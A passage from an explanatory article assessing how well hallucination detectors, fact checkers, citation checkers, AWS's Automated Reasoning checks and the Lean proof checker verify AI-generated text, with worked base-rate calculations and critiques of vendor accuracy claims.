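One of their four test sets, FaithBench, consists of 75 articles from the old leaderboard, each with summaries by ten language models. People marked the hallucinations in all 750 summaries. They labelled a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or had no support, "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" if they couldn't decide. The comparison used only the 396 summaries with an unwanted hallucination and the 203 with none. These are some of the results in balanced accuracy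 for detectors that judged each summary whole:

| | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

No detector in the study averaged higher than GPT-4o, at 77.4%. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% on FaithBench, barely better than guessing. That score and its macro F1 of 32.9% together imply that it caught about 8% of the bad summaries and passed more than 97% of the good ones. Its score rose to 66.7% when a language model first split the summaries into claims, but the leaderboard scores whole summaries.

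FaithBench is a poor guide to how often a detector is wrong in ordinary use, because it uses articles on which detectors had often disagreed. When two detectors give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose two detectors each judge 950 of 1,000 summaries correctly and disagree on 80. Each must be wrong on 40 of those 80, so a test made of these summaries alone would give both an accuracy of 50% instead of 95%. Such a test would also leave out the ten summaries that both got wrong. FaithBench selected whole articles and used several detectors, so the arithmetic doesn't apply exactly, but its selection also makes detectors look less accurate than they are in ordinary use.

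HHEM-2.1-Open was one of the detectors used in the selection, and Tamber and colleagues warn that this may have lowered its score. But this can't fully explain the result, because two detectors that weren't used in the selection also did poorly. AlignScore scored 50.3%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck fell more than 20 points below its other results. The articles were evidently hard for nearly every detector. HHEM-2.1-Open was also weak on RAGTruth, which wasn't selected this way, even though Vectara had trained it on RAGTruth's training portion. According to Tamber and colleagues, the old leaderboard used this version, so its rates of around 1% were probably too low.

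### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a system that gives a language-model judge examples annotated by people. Before judging a summary of a FaithBench article, it receives the other nine models' summaries of the same article, with the annotators' notes on which passages are hallucinated, which part of the article is relevant and how serious the problem is. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 bad summaries and passed 176 of the 203 good ones. With more annotated examples in the prompt, it caught more bad summaries and passed only slightly fewer good ones. A majority vote among several judges did no better than o3-mini alone.

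The 84.0% leaves out 151 summaries, a fifth of the total, that the annotators called benign or questionable. FaithJudge flagged 72 of them and passed 79. In a separate test that included such summaries and counted them as hallucinated, balanced accuracy was 77.6%.

The same annotators supply both the examples that improve FaithJudge and the answers it is marked against. It is given their annotations of nine summaries and marked on whether it agrees with their annotation of the tenth. Suppose an article says that the Tarnwick Bridge closed to lorries in 1988, and several summaries say that the bridge closed in 1988. If the annotators missed this mistake every time, FaithJudge will probably miss it too and be marked correct. Tamber and colleagues found some wrong annotations in FaithBench, and the annotators agreed poorly on the benign and questionable cases. A high score therefore shows that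 FaithJudge can apply the annotators' judgement to new summaries, which is useful only to the extent that their judgement is good.

FaithJudge can extend human annotators' judgement only to articles they have already worked on. Its leaderboard uses 72 articles from FaithBench and 439 sources from RAGTruth, some of which are for answering questions or describing businesses instead of summarising. This is enough to compare a new language model with older ones. But a hospital that wants to check summaries of yesterday's patient notes can't use the method unless it first pays people to annotate other summaries of the same notes.

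### How a detector can reverse a ranking

A mediocre detector will rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model, but the rates can differ, which may make the ranking wrong.

Take two imaginary models and a detector that catches 80% of hallucinated summaries from either. Model A hallucinates in 1% of its summaries, and the detector wrongly flags 7% of its accurate ones. Model B hallucinates in 3%, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of its accurate ones. The shares flagged are

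Model A: 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.99 = 7.7%

Model B: 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 7.3%

Model B ranks higher, although it hallucinates three times as often. Most of the flags are false alarms, and a difference of two points in the false-positive rate outweighs a difference of two points in real hallucinations. Testing on more articles would make both percentages more precise without putting the models in the right order. (People could check a small sample of each model's summaries and use it to correct the percentages.)

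Differences in summary length could cause a gap like this. If a detector wrongly flags one accurate sentence in a hundred, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of accurate five-sentence summaries and about 7% of seven-sentence ones. A model that paraphrases freely may also set off more false alarms than one that copies phrases from the source.

The old leaderboard's rankings do seem to contain errors. Tamber and colleagues compared its order of FaithBench's ten models with the order according to the human annotators. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order, compared with six for FaithJudge and an average of 22.5 for a random order. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the leaderboard, which used many more articles than FaithBench's 75 disputed ones, but the result is still a reason not to read much into small differences in rank.

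The rates depend more on the choice of judge than the ranks do. Three language models, acting as FaithJudge's judge, each assessed Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers for the same 511 sources. Gemini itself flagged 31 answers as hallucinated, o3-mini flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, or hallucination rates of 6%, 10% and 14%. Gemini found even fewer hallucinations in o3-mini's answers than in its own, so its low count wasn't simply bias towards its own answers. Llama 4 Maverick ranked last with all three judges, including itself.

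### Ranking the competition

Vectara sells both the detector that produces the ranking and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, placed fifth on its *Hallucination Leaderboard* in August 2025, with a hallucination rate of 0.9% as measured by Vectara's detector. There is no evidence that the company biased the results, but it could do so unintentionally. If a company uses the same detector to choose between versions of its model, it will tend to choose versions whose mistakes the detector misses.

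The companies on the leaderboard have an interest in it too. A high ranking is worth more if people trust the leaderboard, so the companies that do well have little reason to question it. Intel's testimonial, *Vectara*, says that Intel's Neural-Chat-7B "has set a new benchmark" there and praises the detector's popularity.

Vectara has a reasonable case for publishing anyway. In a guide published by Hugging Face (2024), a site for sharing AI models, the company said it wanted to "democratize" the evaluation of hallucinations. In the leaderboard's 2023 documentation, it argued that a model can replace human raters as long as its judgements correlate with theirs, and that others can reuse a shared model for their own tests. People have downloaded HHEM more than 3.5 million times. Anyone can test a detector whose weights are public, and the poor results on FaithBench came from testing such a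 detector.

The current leaderboard has lost part of this advantage. Outsiders can try HHEM-2.3 on their own documents in a 30-day free trial, but they can't repeat the ranking without the articles. Keeping them secret does stop developers from training their models on the test. The evidence for the paid detector is weaker. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* shows that it is better than the company's own free version but doesn't compare it with any competitor's product.

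Bespoke-MiniCheck's results in Vectara's tests are easier to trust, because Vectara's researchers had nothing to gain from another firm's detector doing well. It beat HHEM-2.1-Open on all four test sets when both judged whole summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck is a commercial version of MiniCheck, a research project that trained small detectors on false examples written by GPT-4. It is far larger than HHEM, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) to HHEM's 110 million, and it costs more to run. Its rank also depends on how accurately the test examples are labeled. In another comparison, MiniCheck's rank changed when researchers corrected the labels.

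### Originality.ai's study of its own fact checker

Originality.ai sells tools to publishers and marketers, including a fact checker that labels each claim as potentially true or false and links to sources. Its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Gillham, is the named author of *AI Fact Checking Accuracy Study*, which compares the checker with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The study used 4,638 claims from three public collections. It took a sample from FEVER, whose claims people wrote from Wikipedia sentences. The other two collections were SciFact, which contains scientific claims written by experts, and AVeriTeC, which gathers real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations.

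| | Originality.ai | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.69% | 83.40% | 86.67% |
| True claims accepted | 83.5% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| False claims caught | about 88% | about 83% | about 93% |

The company reports "a slight lead" in accuracy over GPT-5. The lead is 0.02 percentage points, or about one claim out of 4,638. The company also claims the best recall, but recall here means the share of *true* claims that a checker accepts. Most people buy a fact checker to find false claims, and GPT-5 found more of them. The study doesn't report the share of false claims each checker found, but it can be calculated from the counts in the results.

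The choice of measure is defensible. About 60% of the claims in the study were false, but the share is usually much lower in text meant for publication. If 10% of claims were false and the error rates stayed the same, 37% of Originality.ai's flags would be right, compared with 31% of GPT-5's, because GPT-5 wrongly rejects more true claims. An editor might well prefer Originality.ai's checker for that reason. It was also more accurate than GPT-5 on SciFact (88.7% to 80.8%), though GPT-5 was ahead on the other two collections.

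The choice of data does more to inflate all three checkers' scores. Originality.ai's tool can only answer true or false, so the study removed every claim without enough evidence for either answer. In Guan and colleagues' study, a quarter of GPT-3.5's sentences lacked such evidence. None of the claims came from AI-generated text. They were also supplied ready-made, so the results don't cover how well the checkers extract claims from an article.

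Originality.ai also edited the labels used to score the checkers. After running all three checkers on 1,000 FEVER claims, its staff inspected the 176 on which at least one checker disagreed with the original label. They corrected some labels and dropped 72 claims as ambiguous. FaithBench instead kept the disputed cases, and its scores came out low. Originality.ai's checker scored a high 97.8% on the remaining 928 claims. If it had been right about half of the 72, it would have scored 94.4% on the full thousand. Staff didn't inspect the claims on which all three checkers agreed with the original label, so any wrong labels among them remained. The editing doesn't seem to have favoured the company's own product, since GPT-5 scored 99.6% on the same claims.

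The study compares Originality.ai's fact checker with two general-purpose models from one company, GPT-4o and GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether another specialised fact checker would do better. It doesn't give the prompts for the two models or state whether they could search the web. Search access could matter a good deal for AVeriTeC, because professional fact-checkers have already investigated its claims and a search may turn up their conclusions. Someone outside Originality.ai could rerun the comparison on the public collections and disclose the prompts and search settings. The study cites outside research on how often language models hallucinate, but no outside test of Originality.ai's fact checker.

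## Reference checkers: finding citations to works that do not exist

A paper's reference list seems like the easiest part to check, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't, while people can disagree about whether a summary is faithful to an article. Publishers and libraries keep records of most scholarly works, independently of the language model that wrote the reference. Many papers also have an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page) or a number from arXiv, an online archive of research papers.

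Finding a work in a catalogue confirms that it exists, but failing to find it doesn't prove that it was invented, because it may be in a catalogue that the checker didn't search or in no catalogue at all. Many bad references are partly right, such as a real title with invented authors, so someone has to decide how wrong a reference can be before it counts as fabricated.

### How GPTZero's checker works

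GPTZero, a Canadian company known for software that detects AI-written text, also sells a reference checker called Hallucination Check. The company's technical report, *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, by Shmatko and Esau, describes five stages, which a real case can illustrate. A paper accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited "Webvoyager: Building an end-to-end web agent with large multimodal models" and listed John Doe and Jane Smith as its authors.

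The program first finds each reference in the document and splits it into authors, title, journal and so on. It then searches databases for references with authors and a title, and uses a language model to interpret informal references and very famous works, such as the Bible. If a reference is impossible to check, such as "Ibid." or a private letter, the program labels it "unknown" and does not check it further.

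The program searches GPTZero's own database, outside bibliographic services and the web, and keeps the closest results. It then compares six components of the reference with each result: title, authors, publisher or journal, date, URL and DOI. To decide whether two components match, it considers their meaning as well as how many letters differ, because a small difference in wording does not always indicate a different work. *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are the same book, but "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo" is not *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*.

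Finally, fixed rules turn the comparisons into one of five classes:

| Class | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Exists | Title and authors match; or the title and the URL or DOI match and there are no authors to compare; or the source is very famous |
| Exists with minor issues | The work exists but a detail such as the year is wrong; or the title or authors match only partly and the URL or DOI matches |
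| Fake | The title or the authors don't match; or the authors match weakly and the URL, DOI or journal conflicts; or the reference is only a URL, and the link is dead |
| Unknown | The source isn't online, or the reference contains too little information |
| Unsure | Anything else |

The Webvoyager reference has a real title, but its authors don't match, so it counts as fake under the rules. Its arXiv number also led to a different paper.

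The rule about dead links is hard to defend, because a web page may well have existed when the author cited it. GPTZero's own definition of a hallucinated citation excludes dead URLs, since people produce those too.

### The scan of NeurIPS papers

For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues ran the checker on 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers. They listed 100 fabricated references from 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. According to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, a member of GPTZero's machine-learning team checked every flagged reference by hand. The list is not a full count, since the company says it found hundreds.

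Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by type. In 66, everything was invented, and another 27 mixed real and false details. One of the 27 cites MuSR, a real paper, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it and names the wrong conference. It seems a stretch to call this a citation to a work that doesn't exist. After GPTZero published its list, AutoSciDACT, another paper on the list, supplied the real article it had meant to cite, which had a different title and arXiv number.

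The NeurIPS board told Goldman that such errors don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. This is plausible for many of the 27, but much less so when every detail of a reference is invented.

Ansari also found one of the fakes in an earlier preprint and suggested that a language model had learned it from there. But the preprint and the later paper are both called NFL-BA and appear to be versions of the same project, so the authors may have reused their own reference list. Either way, a web search for the fake work's title can now find a page that mentions it, so a checker has to distinguish a mention of a work from the work itself.

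### Two tests with very different results

GPTZero tested its checker on 98 difficult references from its earlier investigations. At least two annotators reviewed each one, and they judged 52 to be fake. The checker flagged 49 of these, a sensitivity of 94.2% (95% interval about 84% to 98%), and wrongly flagged two of the other 46. To measure false alarms on more ordinary material, the company ran the checker on 419 real references from peer-reviewed papers. It flagged two as fake, a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

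These figures, like Vectara's for its detector, come from the seller, but they are more informative than GPTZero's other claims. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues say that the checker catches 99 of 100 flawed citations. They describe its false-positive rate as "higher" but don't give a number. The company told Goldman that the checker is more than 99% accurate.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five openly available tools on 104 references from three documents. They checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

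| | Problem references caught | Sensitivity | Sound references flagged | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 97% | 36 of 71 | 51% | 73% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 94% | 34 of 71 | 48% | 73% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 88% | 28 of 71 | 39% | 74% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 73% | 53 of 71 | 75% | 49% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 55% | 20 of 71 | 28% | 63% |

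RefChecker missed only one problem, but it also flagged half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms and missed nearly half of the problems. HalRef did no better than guessing.

Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the errors to extracting the references from the PDF, which happens before any search. A PDF stores where text sits on the page and often doesn't mark where one reference ends and the next begins. If the program loses a space or cuts a title in half, its search fails and a real paper looks invented. HalRef is designed for papers in the two-column format of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which may have hurt its results if the documents used other layouts.

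Missing database records also cause false alarms, but coverage can't be the whole explanation. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms than Hallucinator, even though it searches local copies of only three databases and Hallucinator searches at least nine sources. Online databases also limit automated queries, and a tool that treats an unanswered query as a search with no match will flag real papers.

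GPTZero's reported false-positive rate is a hundred times lower than RefChecker's, but the two rates come from different tests and are not directly comparable. Badalova and Mayr's 33 problems include wrong DOIs, wrong venues and errors in publication status, so tools that react to small faults do better on their test, and such tools are also more likely to flag harmless variations. GPTZero counted only the verdict "fake" as a false alarm. Its checker rated another 26 of the 419 real references a "partial match", and counting those as flags would raise its rate from 0.5% to 6.7%. The references also differed, and one document supplied 26 of Badalova and Mayr's 33 problems. Neither test ran GPTZero's checker and the open tools on the same references.

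### How many flags would be right?

Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% can matter if fabricated references are rare. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, Yin searched for each title in large databases, then compared the share not found with the share from before language models were widely used. This design is sensible because real works missing from the databases appear in both periods and largely cancel out. The estimated rates for 2025 were 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists.

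At PubMed Central's rate, 270 of every 100,000 references are fabricated and 99,730 are real. A checker with GPTZero's reported error rates would produce

fakes flagged = 0.942 × 270 ≈ 254

real references flagged = (2 ÷ 419) × 99,730 ≈ 476

share of flags that are right = 254 ÷ (254 + 476) ≈ 35%

About two flags in three would be wrong, but this estimate rests on only two false alarms. The upper end of the 95% interval for 2 in 419 is about 1.7%. At that rate, the checker would flag around 1,700 real references, and only 13% of its flags would be right. With RefChecker's rates from the other test, about one flag in 200 would be right.

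The base rate is uncertain too. Badalova and Mayr also describe an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central's open-access papers, or 0.004%. Yin's estimate for the same archive is more than 60 times higher. This is partly because the *Lancet* audit includes 2023 and 2024, when fabrication was rarer. The audit also checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which a model may well leave out when it invents a reference. If 0.004% of references are fabricated, about 1% of the flags from GPTZero's checker would be right.

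Results from real use fit the calculation fairly well. In December 2025, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review at ICLR, another leading AI conference (*GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*). GPTZero later reported that the checker flagged 90 papers and that people confirmed a fabricated reference in 50 of them. So 40 of the remaining 250 papers, or 16%, had only false alarms. The papers in Yin's audit average 44 references. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.5% per reference gives a paper with 44 sound references about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

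More than half of the flagged papers contained a fake, but only because fakes were so common in this sample. If a sixth of all ICLR submissions had contained one, that would have been over 3,000 papers. ICLR (2026) reported rejecting 779 papers without full review for violations of every kind. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, which may account for some of the difference, but GPTZero's sample may also have been unusual.

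Other audits have found the problem on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or valid variants, but it confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified about 300 affected papers at ACL conferences, half of them at a single conference in 2025.

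### An audit that mostly found its own mistakes

In January 2026, the management researcher H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. A reader asked how that figure related to the paper's own breakdown of errors. The question led to a second audit and a published correction by İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

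The original program had read the references from PDFs. Where a PDF had lost the space after a DOI, the program added the next word to the DOI, so the link led nowhere. It also treated fragments of tables as references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter used the papers' source files. None of the 939 "phantom" citations was a fabrication: 652 were real works that the new program could verify automatically, and 208 matched no reference in the source files.

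The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine were in papers from which the old program had extracted nothing. The old audit had found no real cases and had overstated the problem more than a hundredfold.

İlter calls nine of the fakes "chimeric" because they combine details from real publications. Two have the correct arXiv number of the paper they distort, so following the link seems to confirm them. An automated comparison of authors singled out only two of the nine.

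The figure of 0.14% may be too low. İlter's program accepted any reference whose title closely matched a real work, and compared authors only for the rest. The Webvoyager reference, which has a real title and invented authors, would probably have passed. İlter also prepared the manual verdicts with help from a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and no second person checked them independently. But he published the verdicts and the evidence for them, so others can check them.

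### When one checker's findings become another's answer key

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a free checker on the website AtomGPT.org using GPTZero's list of 100 fakes as the answer key. The AtomGPT checker uses a language model to split up each reference, then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of over 200 million papers. It scores the best match out of 100:

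score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.25 × author similarity + 0.15 × journal similarity

The checker labels a citation "verified" if it scores at least 80, "partial" if it scores 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores lower. It labelled 66 of the 100 fakes "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified". Neralla and colleagues report a detection rate of 94% if "partial" counts as a detection, or 66% if only "likely hallucinated" does.

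The weights turned out to be poorly chosen, because fake references often had titles close to those of real papers, and the authors' names were much more useful for exposing them. If the program can't read a component, it uses the title score instead. A fake with a perfect title, no matching authors and no readable journal therefore scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, or "partial". If the program can't read the authors' names either, the fake scores 100 and is labelled "verified".

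A list of only fake references can't reveal false alarms, and Neralla and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Counting "partial" as a detection is also generous, because nobody measured how many real references receive that label. Neralla and colleagues describe CheckIfExist as nearly identical in design to AtomGPT's checker, and CheckIfExist flagged 48% of sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test. CheckIfExist also searches more databases, so there is little reason to assume that AtomGPT's checker does much better.

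The list may also make a checker look more sensitive than it is, because it contains only fakes that GPTZero's checker had already found. Suppose the NeurIPS papers contained 150 fakes, of which GPTZero's checker found 100 and missed the 50 hardest. A second checker that catches 94 of the 100 and 20 of the other 50 has a true sensitivity of 76% but scores 94% against the list. The fakes in GPTZero's own test also came from its earlier investigations. If the company found those fakes with an earlier version of the same checker, its figure of 94.2% has the same weakness.

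Neralla and colleagues are somewhat reassured by Ansari's analysis of the same list, which counted 66 total fabrications and 27 partial ones, close to their own 66 and 28. But they didn't show that the two groups of 66 contain the same references, and Ansari worked from GPTZero's notes. Three pieces of research therefore depend on the same initial scan and the judgement of one company's staff. The staff's judgement is probably good for most of the 100, because anyone can look up the references and very few authors have objected. But looking them up can't reveal what the scan missed. To find that, someone would have to check every reference in a random sample of papers, including the ones that no tool had flagged.

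### Penalties, and who pays for a wrong flag

Conferences have begun to act on these tools' results. ICLR 2026 used an automated system that it said had "a significant false positive rate". For example, the system flagged real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed every paper with a flagged reference, ICLR rejected those with a confirmed fake, and authors could appeal. ICLR doesn't name the system, but GPTZero lists ICLR as a user. A false positive rate of 0.5% could fit ICLR's description, because 19,525 submissions with 44 references each would then produce about 4,100 false alarms.

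ACL's 2026 conference rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted, after an automated scan and a review by senior organisers. The papers then had to go through the normal resubmission process.

EMNLP, a major conference on language technology, used GPTZero's checker on every submission in 2026. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026) reports that EMNLP rejected 258 papers with 1,166 authors for unverifiable references. Paperpal sells a competing checker and was summarising EMNLP's statement. A paper failed if at least one cited title didn't exist, or if at least three references had half or more of their authors wrong. GPTZero's own rules are stricter and count a reference as fake after a single author mismatch.

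EACL has announced similar screening for its 2027 conference. It may reject a paper over "any unverifiable reference" and exclude all the paper's authors from the conference in 2027 and 2028. The wording is worrying if organisers take it literally, because 19 references in İlter's audit were to real works that the databases he searched didn't list.

arXiv may suspend authors for a year, but only with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, according to CERN Courier (2026). After the suspension, another outlet must accept their papers before arXiv will, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

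False alarms first take up the time of the organisers who check the flags, often as volunteers. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the 730 flags in the example above take about 61 hours, including 40 spent on real references. Checking all 100,000 references by hand would take about 8,300 hours, so a checker can save a great deal of work even if most of its flags are wrong.

If the organisers wrongly confirm a flag, they harm the authors, including co-authors who never worked on the reference list, far more than GPTZero. GPTZero does warn in its technical report that the checker provides evidence and "is not an oracle". An appeal is particularly useful here because the authors can usually settle the matter by producing the cited work. Organisers who reject a paper have only failed to find that work, perhaps after a careful search, and can't prove that it doesn't exist.

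### Real references that don't support the claim

An article might state that the Tarnwick Bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day and cite a real traffic survey that never mentions the bridge. Every tool described above could correctly report that the survey exists. Paperpal gives a subtler example, in which a paper reports a correlation and an author citing it describes the relationship as causal.

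Checking whether a cited work supports a claim means comparing the claim with a given document, which is the faithfulness problem again. The tool needs the full text, which is often behind a paywall, and has to find the relevant passage. None of the tests of reference checkers above measured how well the tools do this. Paperpal says its checker covers support, but its article gives no error rate.

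The detectors that Tamber and colleagues compared and the verifier in *Beyond fabrication* often accepted statements that their sources didn't support, so mistakes are probably common. For now, a clean result from a reference checker is good evidence that the cited works exist, but we can infer very little from it about whether the author has read them.

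## Checking by formal logic: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks and the Lean proof checker

Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand can take a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. Checking by formal logic also relies on checking being easier than finding. People don't need to trust the system that does the difficult work, only the small, exact part that checks the result.

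### A leave policy in logic

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's own rules. A language model first translates a policy document, such as a staff handbook, into logical rules, which the customer can revise. Whenever the chatbot answers a question, a model translates the question and the answer into logical statements. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then tests the answer against the rules.

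Suppose a handbook states, "Employees qualify for study leave if they have worked here for at least 12 months and give at least 30 days' notice." In logic this becomes

qualifies ↔ (months ≥ 12 and notice ≥ 30)

where ↔ means "if and only if". An employee who has worked there for 14 months and given 21 days' notice asks about study leave, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, you qualify." The solver looks for a way to make the rule, the facts and the answer true together. There is none, because 21 is less than 30, so the answer contradicts the policy. To find out whether an answer follows from the policy, the solver looks for a way to make the rule and the facts true but the answer false. If there is none, the answer follows.

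| Facts in the question | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months, 45 days' notice | "You qualify" | Follows from the policy |
| 14 months, 21 days' notice | "You qualify" | Contradicts the policy |
| 14 months, notice not mentioned | "You qualify" | Neither |

The solver is exact, but it works only on the statements it receives. If the translation turns "and" into "or", the solver will accept the wrong answer in the second row. A subtler mistake is to take the handbook's "if" literally, so that meeting both conditions is enough but not necessarily required. The rule then implies nothing about people who fail a condition, and the result in the second row becomes "neither". Most readers would assume the conditions are required, although this isn't stated.

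The model can also make mistakes when it translates the question into logic. An employee who gives notice on 3 March for leave starting on 1 April has given 29 days' notice. If the model counts both dates, it gets 30, and the solver correctly reasons from that wrong number that the employee qualifies.

A user of the tool therefore still relies on the policy, its translation into rules, the translation of each question and answer, and the solver. The policy's translation is fairly easy to check, because it happens once and experts can read the rules. Customers can also test the rules on sample questions and answers, which the tool has been able to generate since 2025 (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*). Someone still has to decide the right result for each sample, so the samples and their results form a small answer key.

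The translation of questions and answers is more likely to let errors through, because it is done afresh each time, perhaps thousands of times a day, and people can't read every result. Translating each answer several times and comparing the versions would catch mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a misreading that the model makes every time. Even with a perfect translation, the check shows only that an answer is consistent with the handbook, which may be out of date.

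### What Amazon's 99% could mean

AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), described the tool as "not guessing or predicting accuracy" and said it would "definitively verify compliance" with a policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the 99% figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

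A sound solver makes no mistakes about what follows from what, so the missing 1% presumably comes from translation or from wrong labels in the test. Even with formal logic, measuring the tool's accuracy still requires comparing its verdicts with an answer key. "Up to" suggests that the figure is the best result from several tests, not the average.

The phrase "accuracy at detecting correct responses" could mean at least two things. One is that the tool approves 99% of correct answers. If 900 of 1,000 answers were correct, 891 of those would pass, but the figure doesn't show how many of the 100 wrong answers would pass too. If half did, 50 of the 941 approved answers, or about 5%, would be wrong. The phrase could also mean that 99% of approved answers are correct. Approvals would then be reliable, but the tool might approve only 600 answers and leave out 306 correct ones. The advertised figure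 therefore doesn't establish what share of approved answers are wrong, which a company needs to know if it wants to avoid giving customers wrong answers.

*Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE, warns that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and is unsuitable for subjective decisions. It can still check answers to many questions, such as those about refunds or eligibility, where a company has already written exact rules.

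### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics suits this approach much better, because mathematicians already try to define their terms exactly. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. It is the most popular such system among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). People once had to write these proofs by hand, and a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody is going to read all those lines, so trust in the proof depends almost entirely on the program that checks them.

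That program is the kernel, a small part of Lean that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules. One rule allows a proof to go from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The kernel checks that the first ingredient really has the form "if P then Q" and that the second is exactly P. If the second is a slightly different statement, the kernel rejects the step. It works through the whole proof in this way, down to the axioms, the few statements that Lean accepts without proof. (Technically, Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel is a type checker.)

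A person, a search program or a language model can find the steps of a proof by any method, including guesswork, because a wrong step will fail the check. For the same reason, the author's honesty doesn't matter. This is a big advantage over the checkers in earlier sections, where readers always had reason to ask who had paid for the test.

But the kernel is also a program, so it needs checking too. Lean follows the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed an early proof-checking system called Automath. Under this criterion, a proof system should produce complete proofs that are simple enough for an independently written program to check. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text, describes a design in which proof-finding programs write out a certificate and a separate checker validates it later. Anyone who distrusts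 Lean's developers can write another checker and run it on the same certificate.

### When two checkers accepted a false proof

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

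The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs. Leonardo de Moura created Lean and now works at AWS. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but the old version had a different bug, which the proof also exploited. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had ported the relevant code from the kernel. A second checker is much less useful if it copies the first, and the same problem affects checkers that rely on statistics.

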